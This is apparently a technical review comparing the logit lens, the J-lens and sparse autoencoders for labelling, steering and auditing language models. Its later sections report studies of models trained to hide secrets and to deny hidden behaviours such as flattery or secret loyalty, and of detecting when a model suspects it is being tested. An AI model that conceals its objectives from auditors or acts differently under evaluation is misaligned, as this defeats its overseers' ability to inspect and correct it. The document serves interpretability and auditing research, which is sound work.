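To search a dictionary for unknown concepts, researchers need labels for its latents. They usually label a latent by running the model on a large corpus, collecting the passages where the latent is most active, and asking another language model to summarise what those passages have in common. GPT-4 used such passages to write its descriptions of GPT-2's neurons, which Huang and colleagues found unreliable.

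The other method applies the logit lens to the latent itself. Multiplying its decoder direction $d_i$ by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token:

$$s_i = d_i\,W_U$$

A feature's ranking of tokens is the same on every prompt, as it is for the MLP value vectors that Geva and colleagues projected, so computing it requires no input text.

These are the scores for the two latents that were active in the toy SAE:

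| | France | Paris | the | capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Latent D | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 2.0 × A + 0.2 × D | 1.72 | 1.04 | 0 | 1.38 |

Latent A promotes "France", "capital" and "Paris", so a reader might label it "France and its capital". Latent D promotes "France" and suppresses "Paris", which suggests the country rather than the city. The bottom row is the sum of the scores weighted by the latents' activations, and matches the logit lens output for the SAE's reconstruction, (1.72, 1.04, 0). If we ignore normalisation, the lens reading of a hidden state is therefore the weighted sum of the readings of its active latents, plus the contributions of the decoder bias and the reconstruction error.

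### The shape of the token scores

A real latent has tens of thousands of token scores, and the top ten can give the wrong impression of the rest. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, looked at the whole distribution for latents from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. It was usually close to a bell curve with a few outliers, which were often related words. To find latents with other shapes, they used the standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how widely the scores spread around their mean $\mu$, and two further statistics:

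$$\text{skewness} = \text{mean}\left[\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3\right] \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \text{mean}\left[\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right]$$

Cubing preserves the sign, so skewness is positive if the most extreme scores are mostly high and negative if they are mostly low. Skewness therefore separates latents that promote a group of tokens from latents that suppress one. The fourth power ignores the sign and magnifies outliers, so kurtosis is high for latents that strongly affect a few tokens. A bell curve has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. If 20 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens scored ten standard deviations above the mean of an otherwise bell-shaped distribution, the skewness would rise to about 0.4 and the kurtosis to about 6.5.

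Bloom and Lin describe four kinds of latent:

| Kind | Token scores | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Local context | High kurtosis, low standard deviation | Promotes a few tokens, such as closing brackets or quotation marks |
| Prediction | High positive skewness | Promotes a class of tokens, such as digits or verbs in one form |
| Suppression | Negative skewness, low kurtosis | Suppresses a class of tokens |
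| Partition | High standard deviation, low kurtosis, often two peaks | Separates, for example, tokens that begin with a space from those that don't |

They did not set exact boundaries or count the latents of each kind, and they were unsure whether suppression and partition latents are distinct.

They also borrowed a test from biology that checks whether a chosen set of tokens clusters at one end of a latent's ranking. The top tokens of latent 89 suggested that it promoted two-letter capitalised tokens after a space, but the test and the full distribution showed that it promoted tokens in capitals generally. The test can only find sets that someone has thought to include, and errors in those sets affect the results. For example, one automatic tagger had classified "Viking" and "String" as verbs ending in "-ing".

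Common boys' names and titles such as "Mr" scored highly for latent 2896, and its lowest-scoring tokens were mostly related to women, so "boys' names" was a poor description of it. In text, it was often active on punctuation after "he" or "his". A summary of those passages would miss its effect on the output, and its token scores do not show that it responds to punctuation.

### What activates a latent and what it promotes

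An input-based label describes when a latent is active, which depends on its encoder. An output-based label describes what the latent makes the model more likely to write, which depends on its decoder and the layers that follow. The two labels can differ. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that is active in sentences about business competition and promotes words about war. Knowing both makes the feature easier to understand, because the model can use it to write "trade war" or "bidding war".

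Gur-Arieh and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write labels from activating texts, from the tokens with the highest and lowest scores, or from both. They tested each label in two ways. In the input test, another language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the latent more on average. In the output test, a judge saw three sets of texts, which the model had written while the researchers amplified either this latent or one of two random ones. The judge had to pick the set that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

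For residual-stream latents in Gemma 2 2B, about 57% of input-based labels passed the input test and 49% passed the output test. Of the labels based on token scores, 57% passed the output test. Giving the labeller both the texts and the token scores raised the pass rate on the input test to 67%, and the best combinations reached about 66% on the output test, so the two sources complement each other. For latents trained on MLP outputs, even the best methods passed the output test only 45–50% of the time.

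The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 latents. The labels were similar for 41%. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, as in the war example. For another 23%, the output-based label was a more general version of the input-based one. The remaining 13% had no clear connection. The comparison covered only labels that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among latents in general.

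Token scores can also help find inputs that activate seemingly dead latents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents that had not activated on any text in a public database, and built prompts from the tokens those latents promoted or suppressed. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream latents and 9% of the MLP latents. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start-of-text marker and a single token. The criterion was lenient, since only one of about 1,600 prompts had to work, but the result shows that some seemingly dead latents do activate on inputs missing from the database.

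The token scores are most reliable near the output. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studied a latent in the last layer of a two-layer model. The latent was active when the model should repeat the word "board" from earlier in the text, and "board" was also its highest-scoring token. When the researchers ablated the latent over 10 million tokens, 82% of the increase in loss came from places where "board" was the correct next word. No later layer could change this latent's effect, so the logit lens gave an accurate label.

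### Choosing latents for steering

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how the roles of latents change with depth. They listed the 20 tokens with the highest scores for each latent, then calculated an input score and an output score. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear in the list. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent raises the probability of a token from the list after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

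In the first half of Gemma 2's layers, latents tended to have high input scores but output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In between, both scores were low. A latent in layer 8 had variants of "primary" as its top tokens, an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had variants of "hair" as its top tokens, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by a suitable amount led the model to write fluently about a girl's hair.

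A few latents scored high on both measures. One had "contact" as its top token, but when the researchers amplified it, the model kept writing "lenses", which ranked lower on the list. Someone who chose this latent to make the model write about contact would instead get the word that usually follows "contact".

Arad and colleagues then excluded latents with low output scores. Without this filter, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5–0.6 words from the latent's list. For latents with an output score of at least 0.9, the average was 1.1–1.4. Some improvement is almost inevitable, because both measures count tokens from the same list.

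In AxBench, a more independent test, a language model rates whether the steered text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the user's instruction. Keeping only the Gemma 2 9B latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average AxBench score from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues claim a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare the filtered results with AxBench's published scores for SAEs, which were lower than their own unfiltered scores. Against their own baseline, the gains were 86% and 21%. The filter also removes the concepts whose latents steer badly, while AxBench's figures for other methods cover all the concepts. Even with the filter, SAEs scored well below prompting, which scored about 1.07.

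The evidence supports choosing latents for steering by their effect on the output, as Wang and colleagues also found. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents whose activity correlates best with a behaviour doesn't reliably find the most effective ones.

### Effects that pass through later layers

Like direct logit attribution, these token scores cover a latent's direct effect on the logits but not its indirect effects through later attention blocks and MLPs. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, include both:

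$$s_i = \Big(\prod_{k}(I + J_k)\,d_i\Big)W_U$$

The product has one factor for each attention block and MLP after the latent's layer. $J_k$ is the Jacobian of component $k$'s output with respect to its input, computed while the model processes a reference text. Expanding the product gives one term for each route from the latent to the output. The term containing only identity matrices $I$ is the logit lens, and the other terms correspond to routes through one or more later components. The J-lens uses the same kind of matrix, averaged over many prompts and token positions.

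Latent B in the toy SAE has the direction (0, 0, 1), so the logit lens labels it "the". Suppose the later layers move everything on the third axis to the second, as in the earlier example. When B is active, they add (0, 1, −1), so B's total effect is (0, 1, 0) and Query Lens labels it "Paris".

A second version of Query Lens works backwards from the encoder direction to the embedding table. It finds the tokens that would most increase the latent's activation if they replaced the current token. These tokens provide an input-based label without a corpus search.

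Lee and colleagues compared lists of 25 tokens from each method. Their input score is the share of a latent's strongest activating tokens that are in the list. Their output score is the share of the 25 tokens that steering promotes most that are in the list. These are the results for two of the four models, in percent:

| Method | GPT-2 small, input | GPT-2 small, output | Qwen3-1.7B, input | Qwen3-1.7B, output |
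|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, decoder | 11.7 | 12.6 | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| Tuned lens, decoder | 8.2 | 12.0 | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| Query Lens, decoder | 26.4 | 15.2 | 11.7 | 9.4 |
| Query Lens, encoder | 39.3 | 2.0 | 21.7 | 0.6 |

The encoder version identifies far more of the activating tokens than the logit lens. The improvement on the output side is small. In GPT-2, Query Lens finds about four of the 25 tokens that steering promotes most, compared with about three for the logit lens. One reason may be that a Jacobian describes the effect of a very small change, while steering makes a large one. The tuned lens does no better than the logit lens, probably because it learned to translate whole hidden states, which differ in length and structure from a single decoder direction.

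The lists from Query Lens are easier to read than those from the logit lens. GPT-5-nano rated how well each list fitted a single theme, and the average for decoder directions rose from 4.1–5.1 out of 10 with the logit lens to 5.3–7.0 with Query Lens, depending on the model. For one latent in GPT-2, the logit lens gave mostly unrelated fragments, while Query Lens gave "forestry", "deforestation" and "tree". But the ratings measure only coherence, and the output scores suggest that accuracy improved much less.

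Lee and colleagues also propose that each later layer reads latents through its own small set of directions, which they call a channel. They fitted linear maps from decoder directions in GPT-2 to the responses of later layers, and found that maps to the same layer had more similar column spaces than maps to different layers. But a map's column space contains its outputs, so this result shows that each layer writes its responses in characteristic directions. Testing the reading channels would require comparing the maps' row spaces.

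A latent's indirect effects also depend on the rest of the text. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) found that token position accounted for 67.4% of the variance in the measured effects of ablating latents, more than the choice of latent and dictionary combined. Where the position fell in the text and how active the latent was there explained almost none of this, so there is no obvious way to pick a representative position. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) raises the possibility that a latent involved in copying promotes whichever word the model is about to copy. The label "copies an earlier word" could then be correct even though no fixed list of tokens would describe the latent.

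### Sorting latents with the J-lens

The J-lens can label a latent the same way it reads a hidden state, and averaging over prompts removes some of this dependence on context. Gurnee and colleagues describe a latent that activated most strongly on passages about neutron capture, a conference on graph algorithms and the Hubble constant. A label based on these inputs might be "technical writing", but the J-lens gave "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the passages turned out to include hoaxes and April Fools' papers. When the researchers suppressed the latent in the blackmail scenario, the number of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 28 to 10 out of 50, which supports the J-lens label.

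The J-lens can read a transcoder latent's encoder and decoder directions separately. For one latent, the encoder direction gave "water" in several languages along with common French words, and the decoder direction gave "eau" and fragments beginning with "ea". This latent seems to respond to the idea of water in a French context and promote tokens that start the French word for it.

To find out how many SAE latents have a clear reading, Gurnee and colleagues computed the excess kurtosis of the J-lens scores for each of a million latents. Excess kurtosis is 0 for a normal distribution, and most latents had low values. One latent with a value of 20.9, higher than 99.9% of the others, had "limits", "Limit" and "lím" as top tokens. It was active on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "in the range of 0, 1", where the model was not about to write "limit". A latent for the loop variable in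 code that counts down had a value of 0.3, and its top tokens were unrelated to loops.

A latent can also have high kurtosis because it simply triggers the next word. Gurnee and colleagues therefore excluded any latent whose top ten J-lens tokens included the actual next token in more than 10% of the places where it was most active. About 15% of the dictionary still had a clear token reading at the layer where the most latents remained. *Beyond Activation Patterns* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports that a quarter of latents in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models directly predict output tokens. The figures measure different things, since Liu and Deng count latents that Gurnee and colleagues would exclude, but both suggest that output tokens alone can't label most of a dictionary.

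High kurtosis is a sign that a latent favours a few words, but kurtosis can be low for a latent that favours a large class of words, even if that effect is easy to describe. For example, Bloom and Lin counted 2,775 tokens in capitals in GPT-2's vocabulary. If a latent raised the scores of all these tokens by two standard deviations in an otherwise bell-shaped distribution, the kurtosis would be only about 0.4 on the scale that Gurnee and colleagues use, close to the loop variable's 0.3.

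Gurnee and colleagues also warn that SAE latents are imperfect units for this count. One latent may combine a concept that the J-lens can name with information that it can't, though the two should be counted separately. A dictionary that split or merged concepts differently could therefore give a different percentage for the same model.

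## Both methods tried on the same tasks

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments that used only the lens or only an SAE. A few studies have used both for the same task, such as steering a model towards a topic, uncovering something a model was trained to hide, or helping an AI agent audit a model.

### Steering towards a topic

An SAE can edit a hidden state as well as describe it, because its decoder turns activations back into a vector. The logit lens has no decoder, so Bhalla and colleagues built one from the pseudoinverse $W_U^{+}$ of the unembedding matrix. They compute the logits, raise the logit of one token to get an edited list $z'$, and then find the hidden state whose logits come closest to that list:

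$$h' = z'\,W_U^{+}$$

In the toy model, the state (2, 1, 0) gives logits of 2 for "France", 1 for "Paris", 0 for "the" and 1.5 for "capital". To steer towards "Paris", suppose we set its logit to 3, which is 1.5 times the largest logit, and leave the others unchanged. No hidden state has exactly these logits, because the vector for "capital" is the average of those for "France" and "Paris", so its logit would have to be 2.5. The pseudoinverse gives (1.67, 2.67, 0), the state whose logits are closest to the targets in the least-squares sense. "Paris" now ranks first with a logit of 2.67, but the logit for "capital" has also risen, to 2.17.

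Bhalla and colleagues built a decoder for the tuned lens in the same way. With SAEs, they set one latent to a multiple of the largest activation and decoded the result. They also tested linear probes and steering vectors, both derived from pairs of example sentences. The same multiple can be a small edit for one method and a large one for another, so they measured the size of each edit relative to the hidden state:

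$$\frac{\|h' - h\|}{\|h\|}$$

The toy edit has a size of 0.76 on this scale.

The tests used GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with SAEs for all but Llama 2. The ten topics were beauty, chess, coffee, dogs, football, New York, pink, San Francisco, snow and yoga. The 210 prompts, such as a question about the model's favourite dad joke, were open-ended enough for any topic to fit. An edit counted as successful if the topic word appeared in the next 30 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B rated each text for coherence, which covered grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94.

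For edits of the same size, the two lenses generally had the highest success rates. The exception was on Gemma, where a dictionary trained on labelled concepts, called ReFT-r1, did better. This comparison flatters the lenses, because even their smallest edits made the text much less coherent. It is fairer to ask how often each method succeeds while coherence stays within one point of the model's normal average. By this measure, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%, and both were well ahead of SAEs, probes and steering vectors. Simply asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any of them. (GPT-2 small doesn't follow instructions, so prompting was not an option there.)

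Bhalla and colleagues then tried to steer Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B towards religious references, gendered language and French. For the first two, they raised the logits of ten tokens, such as "she", "her" and "herself". They could not use the logit lens for French, because no token stands for the instruction to write in French, and raising the logits of a few French words would only make those words more likely. Prompting had its clearest advantage here, and none of the other methods worked consistently across concepts and models. When lens edits worked, the result usually fitted the prompt. For example, one text about taking a camera into nature went on to mention God's creation. SAE edits more often led to repetition or nonsense, such as the claim that the piano is a "Christian Muslim".

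### Why the SAEs fell behind

Bhalla and colleagues blame the SAEs' poor results mainly on inaccurate labels. One latent labelled "references to coffee" sometimes activated on beans, so amplifying it only sometimes made the model mention coffee.

However, even an accurate label may describe only what activates a latent, not how the latent affects the output. Two other results suggest that this was part of the problem. The topic words were at least ten times less probable after SAE edits than after edits with the other methods. At the highest edit strengths, the lens edits made the model repeat words related to yoga, while the other methods made it repeat unrelated phrases.

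The AxBench results of Arad and colleagues support this explanation. On Gemma 2 9B, the latents they chose for their effect on the output scored 0.47 at layer 31, compared with 0.40 for ReFT-r1, and 0.55 at layer 20, compared with 0.63. Their filter somewhat favors SAEs in this comparison, but the choice of latent clearly explains much of the SAEs' poor performance. It doesn't explain all of it, since even these latents did much worse than prompting.

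Reconstruction error may also have hurt the SAEs' results. Bhalla and colleagues replaced the whole hidden state with the decoder's output, so the reconstruction error became part of the edit. On GPT-2 small, this error was 1.64 times as long as the hidden state, which is worse than replacing the state with zeros. Adding only the latent's decoder direction to the original state would have avoided the error. But reconstruction error can't explain the result on Gemma, where it was 0.52 for the logit lens and 0.38 for the SAE.

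The choice of topics favoured the lens too. The test counted an edit as successful if a particular word appeared, and a lens edit works by raising that word's logit. An SAE edit that made the model describe stretching and breathing exercises without writing "yoga" would count as a failure. Bhalla and colleagues chose these topics because every method had a feature for them and success was easy to check. They call the results a kind of upper bound, since the setting was as easy as possible. They also used keyword detectors for religion and gender. French was the only concept they scored without a word list, and they couldn't use the lens for it.

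Even when both methods succeeded on a topic, their edits were nearly orthogonal. SAE edits were somewhat closer in direction to those of probes and steering vectors. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that these three methods mostly capture what the model has already read, because researchers train or label them using text about the topic, while the lenses capture what comes next. Consistent with this, Arad and colleagues found that few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. A model that has just read about coffee is in a different state from one that is about to write "coffee", so both directions could be right. For the same reason, an SAE's poor steering score is weak evidence that its latents are bad at detecting concepts.

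The best layer for an edit also depends on the method. In GPT-2 small, Bhalla and colleagues repeated the test for beauty, coffee and dogs at every layer. With the multiple held constant, lens edits worked much better in later layers, while SAE edits worked about equally well in all but the first and last. Much larger multiples made lens edits succeed at every layer. A researcher therefore has to tune the edit strength separately for each model, method and layer.

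All four models are old and small by current standards. The later steering results cover SAEs but not the lens, so they can update only half of the comparison. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reports a test by Gurgurov and colleagues, who tried to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in each of 32 languages. Their score combines the share $L$ of replies in the right language with the replies' average relevance $R$:

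$$\text{score} = \frac{2LR}{L + R}$$

A method gets a low score if it produces fluent but irrelevant French, or if it gives a relevant answer in English. Prompting scored 67.7 out of 100. Steering vectors made from average differences between hidden states scored 84.5, and the same technique applied to SAE activations scored 42.3. So a direction in the hidden state can represent "write in French" even though no token does, and prompting isn't always the best method. According to the survey, the gap between the two steering methods could come from reconstruction error, poor coverage of some languages or the quality of the dictionary, and the test doesn't separate these causes.

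The logit lens may still be useful for steering when another method supplies the direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds that logit lens readings strongly predict how well steering vectors work, despite the mismatch between intermediate layers and the unembedding matrix.

### Finding a secret word

Steering tests whether a method can control a model, but researchers more often want to learn something about a model that isn't apparent from its output. To test whether a method helps with this, they can train a model to keep a secret and then check whether the method reveals it.

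In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play the word game Taboo. Each version gives hints about one secret word, such as "smile", but never says it or confirms a correct guess. The word doesn't appear in the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints.

The researchers asked each model for a hint in ten different ways and examined its replies at layer 32 of 42. With the logit lens, they averaged each token's probability over the whole reply, excluded the tokens the model had actually written, and took the highest of the rest as the guess. With an SAE of about 16,000 latents, they took the latent with the highest average activation. They also tried several methods that don't look inside the model:

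| Method | Models whose word it found at least once in ten attempts | Share of all attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the model's reply with a phrase like "My secret word is" | 15% | 2% |
| The same, after three rounds of hints | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another language model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
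| Logit lens, top token | 35% | 16.5% |
| SAE, top latent | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, top five tokens | 75% | 35% |
| SAE, top five latents | 55% | 35% |

The largest difference between the lens and the SAE, 75% against 55%, is only four models out of 20, and with five guesses the two had the same success rate per attempt. The setup also helped both methods. The researchers used layer 32 because the lens often showed the secret word there, and every secret was a single token, which suits the lens. They had already matched SAE latents to the secret words by hand, so the test skipped the difficult step of labelling. Neither method did as well as a language model that just read the hints.

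### Secrets that are not single words

Later the same year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, added two secrets that are harder to express as a token. One model behaves as if it knows whether the user is male or female, for example by recommending a daily iron intake that suits a woman, but denies knowing. The other, based on Llama 3.3 70B, follows an encoded instruction hidden in the prompt, such as to answer like a telegram, without revealing it.

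They also trained new Taboo models after finding a flaw in a previous draft of this study. Training only on conversations about the secret had biased the models' hidden states towards it, which made the lens and the SAE look unrealistically effective. To prevent this, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. The 20 earlier models seem to have been trained only on game conversations, so the results in the table above are probably too high as well.

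In the new tests, a smaller language model acted as the auditor. It received one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of one method, and guessed the secret. The prompts in these exchanges were ordinary questions, requests for hints, or direct demands for the secret.

The SAE's most active latents are often ones that are active on almost any text, so the researchers ranked each latent by

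$$\text{average activation} \times \log\frac{1}{d}$$

where $d$ is the share of all tokens on which the latent is active. With equal activation, a latent active on 1% of tokens scores almost seven times as high as one active on half of them. The auditor received either written labels for the top latents or the tokens closest to their decoder directions. A method related to the logit lens listed the tokens whose input embeddings were closest to the hidden state, with no normalisation or unembedding.

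The results for the word and the user's gender are percentages of correct guesses, and guessing the gender at random would score 50. For the hidden instruction, GPT-4 rated how close the best of five guesses came, on a scale up to 100.

| What the auditor received | Word, ordinary prompts | Word, direct demands | Gender, ordinary | Gender, direct | Instruction, ordinary | Instruction, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
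| The exchange only | 42 | 1 | 52 | 50 | 24 | 13 |
| Logit lens tokens | 84 | 4 | 68 | 66 | 19 | 21 |
| Tokens closest to the hidden state | 85 | 3 | 56 | 58 | 49 | 52 |
| SAE labels | 62 | 1 | 85 | 87 | 20 | 26 |
| Tokens closest to SAE latents | 85 | 3 | 58 | 61 | 35 | 42 |
| A reply that starts "My secret is:" | not tested | 4 | not tested | 95 | not tested | 96 |
| The model writing the user's next message | not tested | 7 | not tested | 98 | not tested | 97 |

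The best method depended on the kind of secret. For a secret word, a list of tokens worked better than SAE labels. For the user's gender, SAE labels worked much better, probably because one label can describe a general property that a lens would spread across many words. For the hidden instruction, the logit lens didn't help on ordinary prompts, but comparing the hidden state with the input embeddings doubled the score. The logit lens shows predictions of the next token, so it can miss an instruction to be theatrical when the model isn't about to write "theatrical". Cywiński and colleagues had expected that input embeddings might instead reveal concepts active at the current position.

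The fifth row shows the two methods combined, with SAE latents expressed as tokens. This worked as well as the lens on the word and better than the lens on the instruction, but lost most of the SAE's advantage on gender. An auditor can evidently learn quite different things from a latent's written label and from its list of tokens.

When the researchers demanded the secret word directly, the logit lens's success rate fell from 84% to 4%. A model can refuse to reveal a word without representing it in its hidden states, and then no method that reads those states can find it. An auditor should therefore study a model while it is doing something that requires the secret.

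Irrelevant readings can also make the auditor less accurate. As a control, the researchers took readings from the original Gemma model, which has no secret word, and gave them to the auditor along with the Taboo model's hints. The auditor's success rate fell from 42% without readings to 19% with either logit lens tokens or SAE labels.

Methods that don't look inside the model again did best overall. Making the model write the user's next message revealed the gender or the instruction almost every time. But these models learned to hide this information in a single round of fine-tuning, and Cywiński and colleagues say it is not yet known whether these methods would work on models that hide information more robustly.

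Newer methods that read hidden states also compete with both. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take hidden states as input and answer questions about them in plain English. They tested this on the same set of secrets, asking for them directly. Their model found the secret word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on hidden states, and scored 59% on the hidden instruction, compared with 52%. It also did better than SAE labels on gender. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only ten hours on one H100 GPU, which is an advantage over SAEs. However, the oracle's answers are generated text, so unlike a lens reading they can't be traced to a fixed calculation.

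### Helping an AI agent audit a model

In the secret-keeping tests, the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, but a real audit would start with less information. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained each model not to admit to its behaviour.

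The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool before submitting ten guesses. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 investigations per tool. The logit lens tool gave readings from layer 50 on 50 general prompts, but only at positions where they differed enough from the model's final prediction. The SAE tool listed the top 50 latents at each position and left out positions where the latents had no common theme.

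With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of investigations. The logit lens and SAEs helped little on any type of model. The best tools, which used another language model to write many varied prompts and collect the replies, raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

How much tools that read or edit hidden states helped depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. On models trained on documents describing the behaviour, with the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained on example conversations, they made almost no difference. The average also includes activation oracles and steering vectors, some of which did considerably better than the lens or SAEs.

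The readings may have contained useful information despite this result. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an agent could fail to make good use of accurate clues from a tool. The agent sometimes used the tool too little, failed to separate useful information from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A more skilled agent might get more out of the same readings.

Anthropic's auditing test of the J-lens, which included the transcript about odd and even numbers, used a stronger investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, and gave it the narrower task of checking 18 specific claims against six transcripts. The investigator could see the J-lens's top 25 words from a single layer at any position it chose. The J-lens did modestly better than SAEs on four claims and worse on one. The answer key was biased towards natural-language autoencoders, but this gave neither the J-lens nor SAEs an obvious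 advantage over the other.

In one transcript, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka alone at night, and the model replied in Russian. According to the answer key, the model had represented the user as Russian before it reached the word "vodka". The investigator found no Russian words in the J-lens output at those early positions, so it rejected the claim and lost points. We can't tell from this test whether the J-lens missed a representation that spans many words or the autoencoder's output described one that didn't exist.

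The J-lens also takes little enough compute to use as an automatic filter. Anthropic's researchers measured how strongly it showed the words "fictional" and "simulation" compared with 100 unrelated words, as a sign that the model suspected a test. An autoencoder-based check had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts for the same suspicion. The two-word score separated those 198 positions from 594 unflagged ones with an AUC of 0.853. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the average score on all 11 sets of tests, and the drop was statistically significant on eight, so the score responds to how artificial a prompt looks. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tested a version of this approach that barely did better than guessing, so anyone using such a score on another model would need to validate it first.

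### Side by side

The table compares the logit lens, the J-lens and SAEs. The compute figures count the multiplications needed to score every entry for one hidden state in a model the size of gpt-oss-120b, excluding those needed to run the model itself.

| | Logit lens | J-lens | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training needed | None | No training, but one average Jacobian per layer, usually from 1,000 short prompts | A separate network for most layers, often trained on billions of tokens, followed by labelling |
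| Cost per reading | 579 million multiplications | 587 million | 47 million with 16,384 latents, 2.9 billion with a million |
| Vocabulary of concepts | Single tokens | Single tokens | Whatever the dictionary has learned, including general properties and concepts that take several tokens to write |
| Usable layers | Mostly later ones (from about 62% of the way through Claude), though earlier in some models | From about 38% of the way through Claude | Any layer with a trained dictionary |
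| Ability to find the unexpected | Can show words nobody was looking for, but mostly ones the model is close to writing | Also shows concepts the model is using without writing them | Can suggest properties nobody has thought of, but misses features outside its dictionary |
| Causal evidence | Good for the next word. Swapping the state or country in questions about capitals worked in 25–38% of cases | The same swaps worked in 92–98% of cases, but rarely on translations and opposites | Strong for some latents, but steering usually works less well than prompting or simple steering vectors |
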